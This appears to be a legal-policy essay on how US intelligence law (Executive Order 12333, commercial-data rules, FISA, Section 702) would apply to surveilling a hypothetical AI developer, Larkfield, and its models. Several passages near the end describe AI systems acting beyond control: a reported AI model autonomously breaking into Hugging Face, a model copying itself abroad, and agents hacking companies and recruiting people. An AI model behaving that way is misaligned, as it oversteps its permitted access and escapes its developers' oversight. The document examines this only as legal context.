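A President can rewrite the whole order. *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities* (Aftergood, 2008) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union thought the 2008 amendments weakened the protections against domestic spying. Members of Congress also objected, but the amendments took effect. The order does not require a President to announce that he has waived a clause in a particular case.

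Larkfield could not sue over a breach of the order alone. The order's last clause provides that it creates no right that a person can enforce against the government, and the NSA's annex has a similar disclaimer. Larkfield could sue if an agency also violated a statute or the Constitution, but the company would first have to learn of the violation.

Some limits don't depend on the order. If a President removed the proviso, FISA would still require a court order to tap Larkfield's offices, and the Fourth Amendment would still restrict searches. The National Security Act of 1947 separately denies the CIA internal security functions. A 2014 statute limits the retention of intercepted communications, and the NSA's annex implements those limits. Removing the proviso would end the protection against quieter methods, such as CIA officers questioning engineers about their employer or analysts searching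 old intercepts for the company's name. Those methods might work better than a wiretap for learning how far Larkfield has automated its research.

Most oversight of the order takes place within the executive branch. Agency heads must report activities that may violate the law or the order to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel of presidential advisers. They must also give inspectors general, general counsels and privacy officials access to the information they need. New procedures go to the House and Senate intelligence committees, which can ask questions and cut budgets.

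The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to add some independence. It should have five members from both parties, confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms. In January 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, when the chair was already leaving. According to The Record, this left a single Republican member and no quorum, so the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. In an interview published by Just Security, LeBlanc warned that weak oversight could expose Americans to excessive surveillance. The remaining member, Beth Williams, disagreed. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* quotes her as saying the board was "open for business" and had lacked a quorum several times before.

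The two members sued, and a federal judge ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit (2025) was not persuaded that the board's inability to do its statutory job without them justified keeping them in place, noting that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and still sided with the government for the time being. By September 2025, the appeal was on hold while the Supreme Court considered the President's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court has since ruled for the President in that case, which EPIC, a privacy group, called "shameful". The ruling makes it unlikely that LeBlanc and Felten will return, so the board's quorum depends on the President nominating new members and the Senate confirming them.

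Even at full strength, the board might not have helped Larkfield much. Williams described its mission as balancing efforts against terrorism with privacy and civil liberties, and White House curiosity about an AI developer is not a counterterrorism effort.

But people who have worked inside the system argue that its lawyers do enforce the order. Robert Eatinger, a former CIA lawyer, rejects the idea that it is an open-ended licence for secret activities. In The Cipher Brief's *Technology Advances Prompt Changes in CIA Collection Procedures*, he says it limits both the kinds of information that agencies may gather about United States persons and the methods they may use. David Kris, a lawyer who has sat on an NSA advisory panel, read the signals intelligence annex closely. In *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, Kris (2021) found no sign of politicised intelligence or of a radical departure from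 "intelligence under law", although he accepted that people could misuse the rules. The annex also requires training, compliance programmes and audits of searches, so if an analyst searched the NSA's database for Larkfield's name, an auditor could find a record of it.

Critics fairly object that the rules change slowly. As emptywheel's *Robert Eatinger Brags That CIA Complies with Law Passed 2 Years Ago* (2017) points out, the CIA worked under procedures dating from 1982 until January 2017, long after its methods of collection had changed. The NSA's previous annex had not been significantly updated since 1988. Kris observes that such documents are so difficult to complete that agencies sometimes finish them only under a hard deadline, and both the CIA's procedures and the NSA's annex came out in the last days of a presidency. None of these rules was written with a model like Larkfield's in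 mind, so the lawyers would apply them by analogy.

The insiders are probably right about the ordinary case. A White House official who asks the NSA to look into Larkfield will face a lawyer whose job is to refuse and who can cite a written rule, a reporting duty and an audit trail. The lawyer is in a much weaker position if the President and the Attorney General want the information, because they can change the rule the lawyer relies on. MINARET is some evidence for both views, since an Attorney General stopped it, but only after six years and a Supreme Court ruling.

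## Bought data and satellite images of AI companies

The White House official who asked about Larkfield could expect only a memo based on public sources, but the agencies count a great deal as public. The procedures of the CIA and the Defense Department define publicly available information to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". An analyst may therefore buy satellite photographs or a database of company records without a warrant or Larkfield's consent. Section 2.3(a) of the President's order permits this. Section 2.3(h) separately permits agencies to collect information from overhead reconnaissance that is not directed at specific United States persons.

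### What the agencies buy

In January 2022 a panel of outside advisers sent the Director of National Intelligence a secret report on commercially available information. The declassified text, ODNI (2022), describes several uses of such data that would easily apply to an AI developer. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, and found foreign researchers studying in the United States who had previously unknown links to their home country's military. It also used the business directory Dun & Bradstreet to trace companies' subsidiaries and affiliates while looking for harmful foreign investment. The same searches could reveal a Larkfield researcher's old co-authors and the other holdings of its Gulf shareholder. A growing data market matters more to the Homeland Security office, which is limited to open and public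 sources, than to an agency that can intercept messages.

An agency still needs a reason to buy information. Defense Department agencies may deliberately acquire information about a United States person only if they reasonably believe they need it for an assigned mission. An interest in foreign investment fits such a mission much better than curiosity about Larkfield's research.

The CIA's procedures also do not treat data as public if a seller has tailored it for the government and a private buyer could not get it. If Larkfield's cloud supplier offered the CIA a confidential report on how Larkfield uses its chips, the report would be commercial but not public. The CIA would need another ground for accepting it, and the proviso on Americans' domestic activities would be an obstacle.

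The panel worried mainly about personal data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), for example, received location data from smartphones around the world. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from lawyers, compliance officials and senior leaders. Staff received that approval five times in two and a half years. The panel pointed out that agencies must use the least intrusive technique, and that this encourages purchases like the DIA's because agency rules rank public information as the least intrusive kind. Yet buying location data on millions of people may invade privacy more than watching one suspect.

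The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue the data they buy, set standards for buying it, and write more precise rules for sensitive data. Cataloguing was difficult, and earlier attempts to reconstruct the agencies' holdings from procurement records had failed.

### The 2024 framework

In June 2023, Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, said the agencies were considering the report's recommendations (ODNI, *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information*, 2023). ODNI (2024) released a policy framework in May 2024 and later replaced it with a formal memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024).

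The framework puts extra controls on "Sensitive CAI", where CAI stands for commercially available information. Data falls into this class if an agency buys it, or gets free what a seller would normally charge for, and expects it to contain either of two things:

- a substantial volume of information that identifies individual Americans
- more than a trivial amount of data on sensitive subjects, such as religion, health or finances, or on activities that reveal someone's pattern of life.

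Before buying such data, an agency must assess its legal authority, the need for the data, its origin and the risks to privacy. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase, and the agency must report such purchases to ODNI every year. In an emergency, the agency may buy first and complete the paperwork promptly afterwards.

Most data about Larkfield as a company would escape these controls, which protect its employees much better. The framework excludes public filings, newspapers and published works, and a table of electricity consumption by building doesn't identify anyone. Larkfield's lawyers would have trouble arguing that the company's financial data is covered. The framework lists financial data as sensitive and adopts the order's definition of a United States person, which includes corporations, but the sentence that lists financial data is about "personal attributes,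 conditions, or identifiers".

The framework remained in use after the change of administration. In August 2025, the U.S. Air Force's *Headquarters Air Force Guidance Memorandum Establishing Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2025) reissued that service's rules under the framework. In May 2026, the U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), which cites a February 2025 version of the framework, gave units nine months to adopt their own policies.

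The Space Force ranks data by sensitivity on a five-step scale. Public records count as not sensitive, as do social media posts under a person's real name. Posts under a username that someone has linked to its owner are at least moderately sensitive. Continuous location data from inside the United States is extremely sensitive, and analysts need approval before they search it. A Larkfield engineer's public career history would be near the bottom of the scale, and continuous location data from her phone would be at the top.

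### Warrants

The Supreme Court has made it harder for the government to demand location data but has not stopped agencies from buying it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Agencies say these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to hand over data. The DIA told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes.

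Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published in July 2026, describes attempts in Congress to close this gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

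Either bill would protect Larkfield's staff more than the company itself. Both bills are based on the warrant requirement, and the police don't need a warrant to read a building permit or a job advertisement, so agencies could still buy those.

### A data centre from above

Images of a data centre are among the most useful data for sale, and government satellites could take them too. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images. It tells users that they may not use images of the United States for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence without a Proper Use Memorandum, a written authorisation for that use. Users also need a legal review before collecting images focused on a particular home or other non-federal facility, such as Larkfield's data centre.

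Work that is neither foreign intelligence nor counterintelligence does not need a memorandum, although some of it still needs a legal review. The rules seem to have been tighter before the current 2017 instruction. According to GCN's *How NGA assists in disaster response* (2016), NGA's disaster office had a memorandum for viewing domestic images, and the rest of the agency could not look at them. Today a planner mapping flood damage to the power grid could probably get a picture of Larkfield's substation more easily than an analyst studying AI developers could.

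Section 2.3(h) would not cover a photograph that an agency took to study Larkfield, because the agency would have directed it at a specific United States person. It would cover a survey of the whole county that included Larkfield's buildings, although an analyst would still need a memorandum to use the picture for intelligence. A newspaper or a foreign government could buy a similar picture from a satellite company without any of these steps.

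This invented example shows how a satellite image could help estimate how many AI chips a company can run. Suppose the image shows 200 cooling units beside Larkfield's new data centre, and the manufacturer's catalogue lists each unit's capacity as 1.5 megawatts. Together they can remove 300 megawatts of heat, or 240 if a fifth of them are spares. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site can run about 240 megawatts of equipment. That is enough for 120,000 AI chips if each uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, or 160,000 if each uses 1.5 kilowatts.

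The analyst could then roughly estimate the largest model Larkfield could train at the site in three months. If each of 120,000 chips performs a thousand trillion useful operations a second, the whole site could perform at most about 10²⁷ operations in that time. Permits and electricity contracts would help to check the estimate, and a series of pictures would show when each building was finished.

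The ceiling is a poor guide to how good the model is, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. Larkfield might also rent chips elsewhere, or use most of its own to serve customers.

### Hiring and staff movements

Job advertisements and career profiles show where a developer is spending its money. If Larkfield advertises for chip designers, it may be planning its own hardware. If it hires eight people within two months who all worked on the same subject at a rival, it has probably started work on that subject. Departures can be informative too, especially when several members of a safety team leave together.

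These sources are much less useful for answering the official's main question. Suppose Larkfield's research staff falls from 400 to 250 while its data centre doubles in size. The internal model may have taken over the work, or Larkfield may have run short of money for salaries or moved people to a project it does not advertise. The chips would draw the same power whether a person or a model had designed the experiments running on them. The data and images also would not reveal Larkfield's training methods, which are in its code and what its researchers know, or the results of tests on a model that nobody outside the company has used.

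Someone inside a company could reveal all of these things, and language models might make bought data more dangerous by making such people easier to identify. Older software linked databases by matching a name or a telephone number. Just Security cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and identified some interviewees after researchers had removed identifying details from the interviews. Models can also read reports, transcripts and posts without an analyst first sorting them into categories, so a few people can search far more material.

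An engineer might complain on a forum, under a false name, that her employer's new model does most of her job. Ten years ago an analyst probably couldn't have identified her. Now an analyst could use a language model to compare her phrasing and the details of her work with public profiles, and infer who she is and that she works for Larkfield. The complaint would then be evidence about an internal-only model, from a source the agency could lawfully buy. The inference could also be wrong, and an engineer who didn't write the complaint might be investigated.

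In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to be free to make "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic had barred it from using the model for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security argues that this prohibition does not cover the government's purchases of commercial data, because the government does not count them as surveillance.

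Just Security is right about that, but the 2024 framework restricts those purchases regardless of what the Pentagon calls them. The framework's weakness is that each agency decides for itself what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' data and which safeguards to apply. It also doesn't address what a language model can infer from data that looked harmless when the agency bought it.

### Records and trained models

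The rules on intelligence data also assume that an agency can find specific information it has stored. In *The Collection Fallacy* (Journal of National Security Law & Policy, 2026), Feldman argues that this assumption fails for large AI models. Training changes a model's weights to reflect patterns in the data and usually leaves no copy of a document that anyone could look up or delete.

ODNI first applied the old rules to such models in interim guidance issued in November 2024. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model has not collected the model's training data, as long as the agency cannot access that data in its original form. But an agency that trains a model further on its own data about Americans must follow its Attorney General procedures, including the rules on keeping, searching and sharing data.

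Feldman argues that under these rules, an agency may have to discard a whole model when one document in its training data reaches its deletion date, because no reliable method short of retraining removes a single document's influence. If sharing the model counts as sharing everything it was trained on, each user may need clearance for millions of documents. Under the guidance, a prompt also counts as a search of the training data, although the model generates an answer instead of retrieving a record. Feldman expects cautious lawyers to conclude that their agencies should not adapt models, which would leave the agencies dependent on commercial models they cannot properly inspect.

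One objection is that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Feldman accepts this but thinks filters, testing and privacy techniques can make the risk manageable, and proposes a safe harbour for models with these safeguards. In the longer term, Feldman wants the procedures to distinguish storing a document from learning from it.

Feldman's argument has limited relevance to intelligence gathering on AI developers because it concerns what an agency may do with information it already holds. It would not give the NSA any new right to collect information about Larkfield. It matters more once the NSA has picked up something by accident. If an intercepted message describes Larkfield's training method and the NSA trains a model on that message, an analyst might later learn the method from the model without seeing Larkfield's name, so there would be no name to mask.

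The proposed safe harbour would not reliably prevent this, because it relies on filters for personally identifiable information, which catch names, addresses and telephone numbers. A training method contains none of these, so a filter that protected the personal information of Larkfield's engineers could still let through the company's most valuable secret.

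## FISA and whether an AI company or its AI systems could be a lawful target

A tap on Larkfield's internal network would give the White House official a much better answer than satellite photographs or job advertisements. It would pick up the test results, the engineers' messages about them and probably the model's own reports. Inside the United States, an agency that wants a tap for intelligence purposes has to use FISA, because Congress made it the only lawful route. A separate part of FISA applies much the same test to physical searches.

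### Getting an order

The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* requires a federal officer seeking a surveillance order to apply under oath, with the Attorney General's approval, to one of eleven judges whom the Chief Justice has chosen from the ordinary federal courts. The officer must swear to facts supporting the belief that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each line, account or building to be tapped. A senior national security official must also certify that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that getting it is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, and that normal investigation could not reasonably get it.

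The judge hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause for both beliefs. If the target is a United States person, the court also has at least one lawyer look for weaknesses in the application, and the judge checks that the official's certification is not clearly wrong. An order can last up to 90 days against an agent of a foreign power who is a United States person, and up to a year against a foreign power or any other agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General may start the surveillance first and apply for an order within seven days.

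An application to tap Larkfield would fail on the first belief, however important its model.

This process will soon cover more surveillance. Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, expired in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Once the existing authorisations run out, agencies collecting inside the United States will generally need an individual order for each target, even for foreigners abroad. Title VII also contained the provisions on surveillance of Americans abroad. Unless Congress replaces them, the main rule protecting Larkfield's London office will be section 2.5 of the President's order, under which the Attorney General, not a judge, decides whether there is probable cause.

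### Foreign powers and their agents

Section 1801 of Title 50 of the US Code defines seven kinds of foreign power:

1. "a foreign government or any component thereof", whether or not the United States recognises it
2. "a faction of a foreign nation or nations", unless United States persons make up a substantial part of it
3. an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls
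4. "a group engaged in international terrorism" or preparing for it
5. "a foreign-based political organization", with the same exception for United States persons as in the second class
6. an entity "directed and controlled by a foreign government or governments", with no need for acknowledgement
7. an entity engaged in "international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", again with the exception for United States persons.

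The definition of an agent is stricter for Americans than for foreigners. A United States person is an agent only if he or she knowingly does one of these things:

- gathers intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that breaks or may break American criminal law
- carries out other secret intelligence activities under the direction of a foreign intelligence service, if they break or are about to break criminal law
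- commits or prepares sabotage or international terrorism for a foreign power
- enters the country under a false identity for a foreign power, or adopts one while there
- helps or conspires with someone else to do any of the first three.

These grounds apply to foreigners too, but a foreigner can also be an agent without having done anything wrong. A foreigner qualifies by acting in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power. A foreigner also qualifies by acting for a foreign power that runs hostile secret intelligence operations in the country, if the circumstances indicate that the person may take part in them.

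### Ownership and control

The Gulf fund's minority stake does not make Larkfield a foreign power. In a 1978 report on the bill that became FISA, a US House committee explained that a foreign government directs and controls a company only when its influence makes the company give up its independent judgment. A law firm that merely represents a foreign government does not qualify, nor does a company that lobbies for one at its request. A shareholder with one board seat can argue with Larkfield's managers but cannot overrule them. If the fund could veto research projects, the case would be harder, and a judge's decision would probably depend on how the fund used its veto.

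The fund is part of a foreign government, so the FBI could get an order against its San Francisco office. A foreign citizen who works for the fund there is an agent of a foreign power because of the job alone. If that employee sits on Larkfield's board, the FBI could tap the employee's email and read the board papers that Larkfield sends. The FBI's purpose would have to be intelligence about the fund, and it could share details about Larkfield only under court-approved rules. Still, taking the fund's money makes it more likely that the government will lawfully see some of Larkfield's secrets.

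If a foreign government did control Larkfield, the company's protection would depend partly on whether the control was open or secret. The President's order withdraws United States person status in both cases, but FISA withdraws it only from a corporation in one of the first three classes of foreign power. The third class requires the foreign government to acknowledge its control openly. The Senate Intelligence Committee read the statute the same way.

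Suppose a foreign ministry secretly owns Larkfield through shell companies, appoints its chief executive and tells it which models to train. Larkfield is then no longer a United States person under the President's order, and the proviso on Americans' domestic activities does not protect it. It is still a United States person under FISA, but it is also a foreign power of the sixth class, and the court could approve surveillance of the whole company for up to a year. Larkfield would keep the extra safeguards for Americans, including the lawyer's review and the rule that information about it must be *necessary* to national security or foreign affairs.

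If the ministry announced that it controlled Larkfield, Larkfield would lose those safeguards too. The Attorney General could then approve some surveillance without a judge, such as monitoring a line that carried only messages between foreign governments and the companies they openly control.

The House committee worried that agencies might claim a company was secretly foreign to listen to its American staff. It therefore stressed that the judge must find both direction and control, and said that surveillance should focus on the company's activities. An agency would need a separate order to focus on an individual employee.

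The prosecution of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is a rare public sign of how the government applies these definitions to companies. In April 2019, prosecutors notified Huawei and its American subsidiary that they would use FISA material in a case about sanctions on Iran (The Japan Times, 2019). In *Is Huawei a 'Foreign Power' or an 'Agent of a Foreign Power'*, Chesney (2019) inferred from the definitions that the court had probably found either that China directed and controlled the companies or that they had secretly gathered intelligence for it.

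In an update, Chesney acknowledged a less interesting explanation, that the FBI might have targeted one person and picked up the companies' messages. The law requires notice in that case too. The prosecution has not resolved the question. JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025) reported that 13 of the 16 charges had survived a motion to dismiss them.

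Chesney also notes that Chinese law requires all Chinese companies to help the government with national security when it asks. This duty alone would not amount to control under the House committee's reading, because a company that must obey some requests can still run its own business.

### A recruited executive

Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays Larkfield's head of research, an American citizen, to report on the internal model. She is an agent of a foreign power because she is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for one and is almost certainly breaking the law. The FBI could get an order covering her phone and work email. Larkfield would not be the target, although the court could order the company to help with the tap and keep it secret. The order would not cover the accounts of colleagues who had nothing to do with her spying.

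If the chief executive and the whole board were working for the foreign service, the FBI might try to target Larkfield itself, which is possible in principle because FISA's definition of a person includes corporations. The statute doesn't define when a corporation acts "knowingly", but courts in criminal cases often attribute what employees know to their employer, and a FISA judge might do the same.

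An agent does not have to be a professional spy. In 2006 a federal judge, T. S. Ellis, upheld FISA surveillance in the prosecution of two former lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Ellis redefined "agent" to reach that result. He had already held that private citizens can break the Espionage Act by passing on national defence information, if they know it is restricted and could harm the United States or help another country. He accepted that the First Amendment protects some gathering and sharing of information, and that protected activity cannot by itself justify surveillance. By that reasoning, a Larkfield manager could safely brief the Gulf fund on the company's revenue, but might become an agent by giving it classified results from a government test of the model.

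Judges can also approve surveillance of people whom the government later fails to convict. Beller describes the case of Xi Xiaoxing, a Temple University physics professor arrested and charged with selling trade secrets to China. Prosecutors told Xi they would use material from FISA surveillance and searches, but later dropped the charges. AI researchers who collaborate with colleagues in China could face the same mistake.

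### Danger and defiance

Suppose instead that no foreign government is involved, but Larkfield's model can design a deadly virus. The closest fit is the seventh class of foreign power, which covers weapons proliferation but excludes organisations substantially composed of United States persons. In the parts of the definition that existed in 1978, the House committee understood "substantially" to mean a significant proportion, which could be less than half. At least two-thirds of Larkfield's researchers are United States persons, so the class does not cover the company.

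The class is also hard to apply to AI models because FISA defines a weapon of mass destruction as an explosive, incendiary or poison gas device, or as a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. A model that explains how to make such a weapon is probably not itself one, and a model that breaks into computer networks fits the definition even less.

Congress has occasionally dropped the requirement of a foreign power, but only for foreigners. A foreigner who takes part in the international spread of weapons of mass destruction counts as an agent of a foreign power even if none is involved. From 2004 Congress treated lone foreign terrorists the same way, but it let that rule lapse in March 2020 except for existing investigations and earlier offences. In 2024 it added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence information, which expanded what agencies could look for but not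 whom they could target. A similar amendment about dangerous AI would still not let an agency tap Larkfield.

The House committee accepted that electronic surveillance met a real intelligence need, and weighed that need against privacy for each type of target. It concluded that the balance required "an absolute prohibition of surveillance" for American citizens who were not agents of a foreign power. The police can still investigate a dangerous company, but they need probable cause that someone is committing one of the serious crimes listed in the criminal wiretap law to get a wiretap.

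Defying the government does not make Larkfield a target either. The First Amendment protects it if it sues the Pentagon or criticises the President, and FISA forbids a judge to treat a United States person as a foreign power or an agent of one solely because of protected activity. Ignoring an export control is not protected, but prosecutors and regulators deal with that. The House committee also anticipated the argument that a company's defiance helps a country such as China. It wrote that a company is not foreign-controlled solely because its activities suit a foreign government.

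### Models as targets

No court has publicly decided how FISA applies to an AI system, so applying the statute's settled wording to software requires inference.

FISA defines a person as an individual or "any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". It does not define "entity", which in ordinary English could cover almost anything. Courts usually interpret a vague word in a list by looking at the words around it, which here all describe people or organisations. FISA's definition of a foreign power also includes an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, so if "entity" covered objects, a government's missiles would be foreign powers. A model is therefore probably not an entity or a person under FISA.

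Writing on AI and the law of agency also suggests that an AI system is not a legal agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that legal agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and that software does not agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, though it also considers a sliding scale on which greater autonomy strengthens the case for agency. FISA defines an agent separately from the common law. But its grounds for treating an American as an agent all require the agent to act knowingly, and a judge would have trouble deciding whether a model had done so.

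*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents are already subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal status, because their actions comply with the law or break it. That fairly describes how they behave, but a FISA judge needs a target that fits the statute.

Treating Larkfield's model as a person would also produce a result that Congress is very unlikely to have intended. FISA's list of United States persons does not include models, so the model would count as a foreigner. The NSA could then target a copy on the servers in London, as a foreigner abroad, far more easily than it could target Larkfield.

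It makes more sense to attribute a model's messages to whoever runs it. When Larkfield's internal model emails test results to an engineer, the legal sender is probably Larkfield, just as it would be if payroll software sent a payslip. Messages between two copies of the model inside the data centre may not be "wire communications" under FISA, because that term covers only messages carried on lines that a common carrier provides or operates. But FISA also covers devices installed to obtain other kinds of information where the police would need a warrant, so an agency would still need an order to tap the private network.

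If a customer's conversation with the model is legally a conversation with Larkfield, Larkfield is a party to it. FISA's rule on wire communications does not apply when a party consents, so the company might be able to let the FBI watch a suspicious account without an order. The customer could argue that Larkfield only provides a service and is not a party. The Congressional Research Service notes that customers can sue communications providers for improperly disclosing their messages. No court has settled which view is right.

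Three situations show how much depends on who is running a model.

Suppose a foreign ministry steals the weights of Larkfield's model and runs it in its own data centre abroad. FISA would not restrict the NSA from intercepting the ministry's messages outside the United States, and the model's American origin would almost certainly make no difference. The NSA might learn what the model could do when it was stolen, which the agency could not have set out to learn from Larkfield. If the ministry rented servers in Virginia instead, the FBI could get a FISA order naming the ministry as the target.

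An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with limited human supervision. Suppose a foreign intelligence service opens an account with an AI company and uses it to run an agent that breaks into American companies. The target would be the foreign service, and the account would be a facility the service is using, so a FISA judge would not have to decide whether the software is a person. The judge could order the AI company to hand over the account's traffic, but not the company's own research.

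People the agent recruits are harder to classify. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents can hire humans for tasks, which makes it less clear who is responsible. An American freelancer who photographs a data centre for an anonymous online client is not knowingly working for a foreign power, so the FBI could not target her under FISA. It might be able to target a foreign freelancer, because one of the grounds for targeting foreigners does not require them to act knowingly.

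**A system outside its developer's control.** In July 2026 an AI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the platform's chief executive told reporters that the model had acted autonomously, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If Larkfield's model did the same, FISA would be of little use, because no foreign power would be involved and losing control of a model does not make Larkfield an agent of one. Investigators could use a criminal warrant, or ask Larkfield and the victim for permission to watch their systems. If the model copied itself to a server abroad, the NSA could probably rely on its presumption about unknown operators there to investigate until the evidence led back to Larkfield.

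After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let authorities shut down a rogue model. Officials could use that power only if they knew about the model. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory reporting of incidents, a power to investigate them and more visibility into how developers use models internally.

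### The Fourth Amendment

Congress could add dangerous AI companies to FISA's list of targets, but the Fourth Amendment would still forbid unreasonable searches. Courts have long recognised that the amendment protects companies as well as people.

Before 1978, three federal appeals courts had allowed some warrantless surveillance to collect foreign intelligence. In 2008, as Just Security recounts, the court that hears FISA appeals approved such surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad, and the FISA courts have since allowed it for agents inside the country. These rulings don't cover an American company that isn't acting for a foreign power. Congress could loosen the rules for such a company, but after Keith it would probably still have to require a judge's approval.

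Larkfield's premises have strong protection against warrantless searches. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a fire inspector needed a warrant to enter a locked warehouse against the owner's wishes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court extended the rule to workplace safety inspectors. A judge can issue an inspection warrant without evidence of a crime, for example under a neutral plan for choosing which sites to inspect. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. However, in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed regulators to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant.

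Companies have less protection for their records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports from a company if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. In *Patel* the Court added that a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before the government punishes it for refusing.

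Larkfield's position is weaker still when another company holds the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's records of his account. The Court later made an exception for phone location data in *Carpenter*, but a cloud supplier's invoices for Larkfield's computing are much more like bank records. The government could probably demand them with a subpoena, and Larkfield would have no constitutional ground to object.

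## Section 702, incidental collection and the unmasking of company names

The FBI needs probable cause to tap Larkfield, but no agency needs it to read what Larkfield's executives write to a manager of the Gulf fund in Abu Dhabi if the manager is the target. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, created this exception. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, but the agencies still collect under approvals the FISA court gave before then.

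### How the programme works

Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA court a set of certifications. Each covers a category of foreign intelligence and comes with procedures for choosing targets, searching the collected data and handling information about Americans. The court checks the certifications and procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, looks at how well the agencies followed the previous procedures, and can approve a certification for up to a year.

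Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the court plays no part in deciding whom the NSA targets. An analyst must write down the facts suggesting that a target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or send intelligence in a certified category. The government can then compel an American provider to hand over the messages in the target's account.

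The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report the full board never voted on, lists four categories, none of them about AI: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. An official in a Chinese science ministry plainly fits the first category. A researcher at a private AI developer in Hangzhou might not fit any, unless the agency can show a link to the Chinese state or to one of the other categories.

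The programme still produces a good deal of intelligence about technology. According to the same staff report, 89% of the FBI's technical reporting on emerging and disruptive technologies in the second half of the 2025 financial year relied on Section 702.

Agencies may not use Section 702 to target a United States person anywhere, or anyone inside the United States. The section also bans reverse targeting, so the NSA could not target one of Larkfield's British engineers in London to read what her colleagues in San Francisco send her.

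This ban depends on the agency's purpose, and an agency can have more than one reason to target someone. The NSA can target the fund manager in Abu Dhabi for what he knows about his own government and still receive everything Larkfield sends him. Justice Department staff review each NSA targeting decision, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board puts the NSA's compliance rate at 99.82% or better from June 2021 to November 2024. But the reviewers work from the reasons analysts write down, so a second, unwritten reason would be hard to spot.

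### Larkfield as a contact

The NSA can collect Larkfield's information under Section 702 when Larkfield's staff write to a target, or when a target writes to someone else about Larkfield. A target must be the sender or a recipient of the message. Until 2017 the NSA also collected some messages that only mentioned a target, and Congress permanently banned that practice in 2024. If two Chinese officials discuss Larkfield and the NSA has targeted neither of them, it cannot collect their conversation under Section 702.

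Nobody outside the government can say how often AI developers turn up in Section 702 collection. Just Security complains that the NSA has always refused to estimate how many American communications it collects.

### Larkfield as a provider

Larkfield may also have to help with the surveillance. Suppose it sells a chatbot called Heron, and a Chinese official in Singapore uses Heron to draft memos. If the NSA targets the official, the agency may want the official's conversations with Heron, which Larkfield has.

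The government can compel Larkfield to supply them only if the company meets the statute's definition of an electronic communication service provider. The definition has long covered telephone companies, email services, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A company whose chatbot stores users' conversations probably already fell into the last group.

In 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act widened the definition. As ODNI quotes it, the new wording adds any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempts places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but none of the exceptions fits a data centre. On its face, the definition now covers both Larkfield and a company that only houses the servers Heron runs on. The government could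 therefore go to the hosting company instead of Larkfield, which might never find out.

The government may be using less power than the wording allows. It told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had applied the new definition in a limited way, as it had promised Congress. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the government's own account, and a later administration could read the definition more broadly. S. 3893, a bill described by the Congressional Research Service, would narrow the definition.

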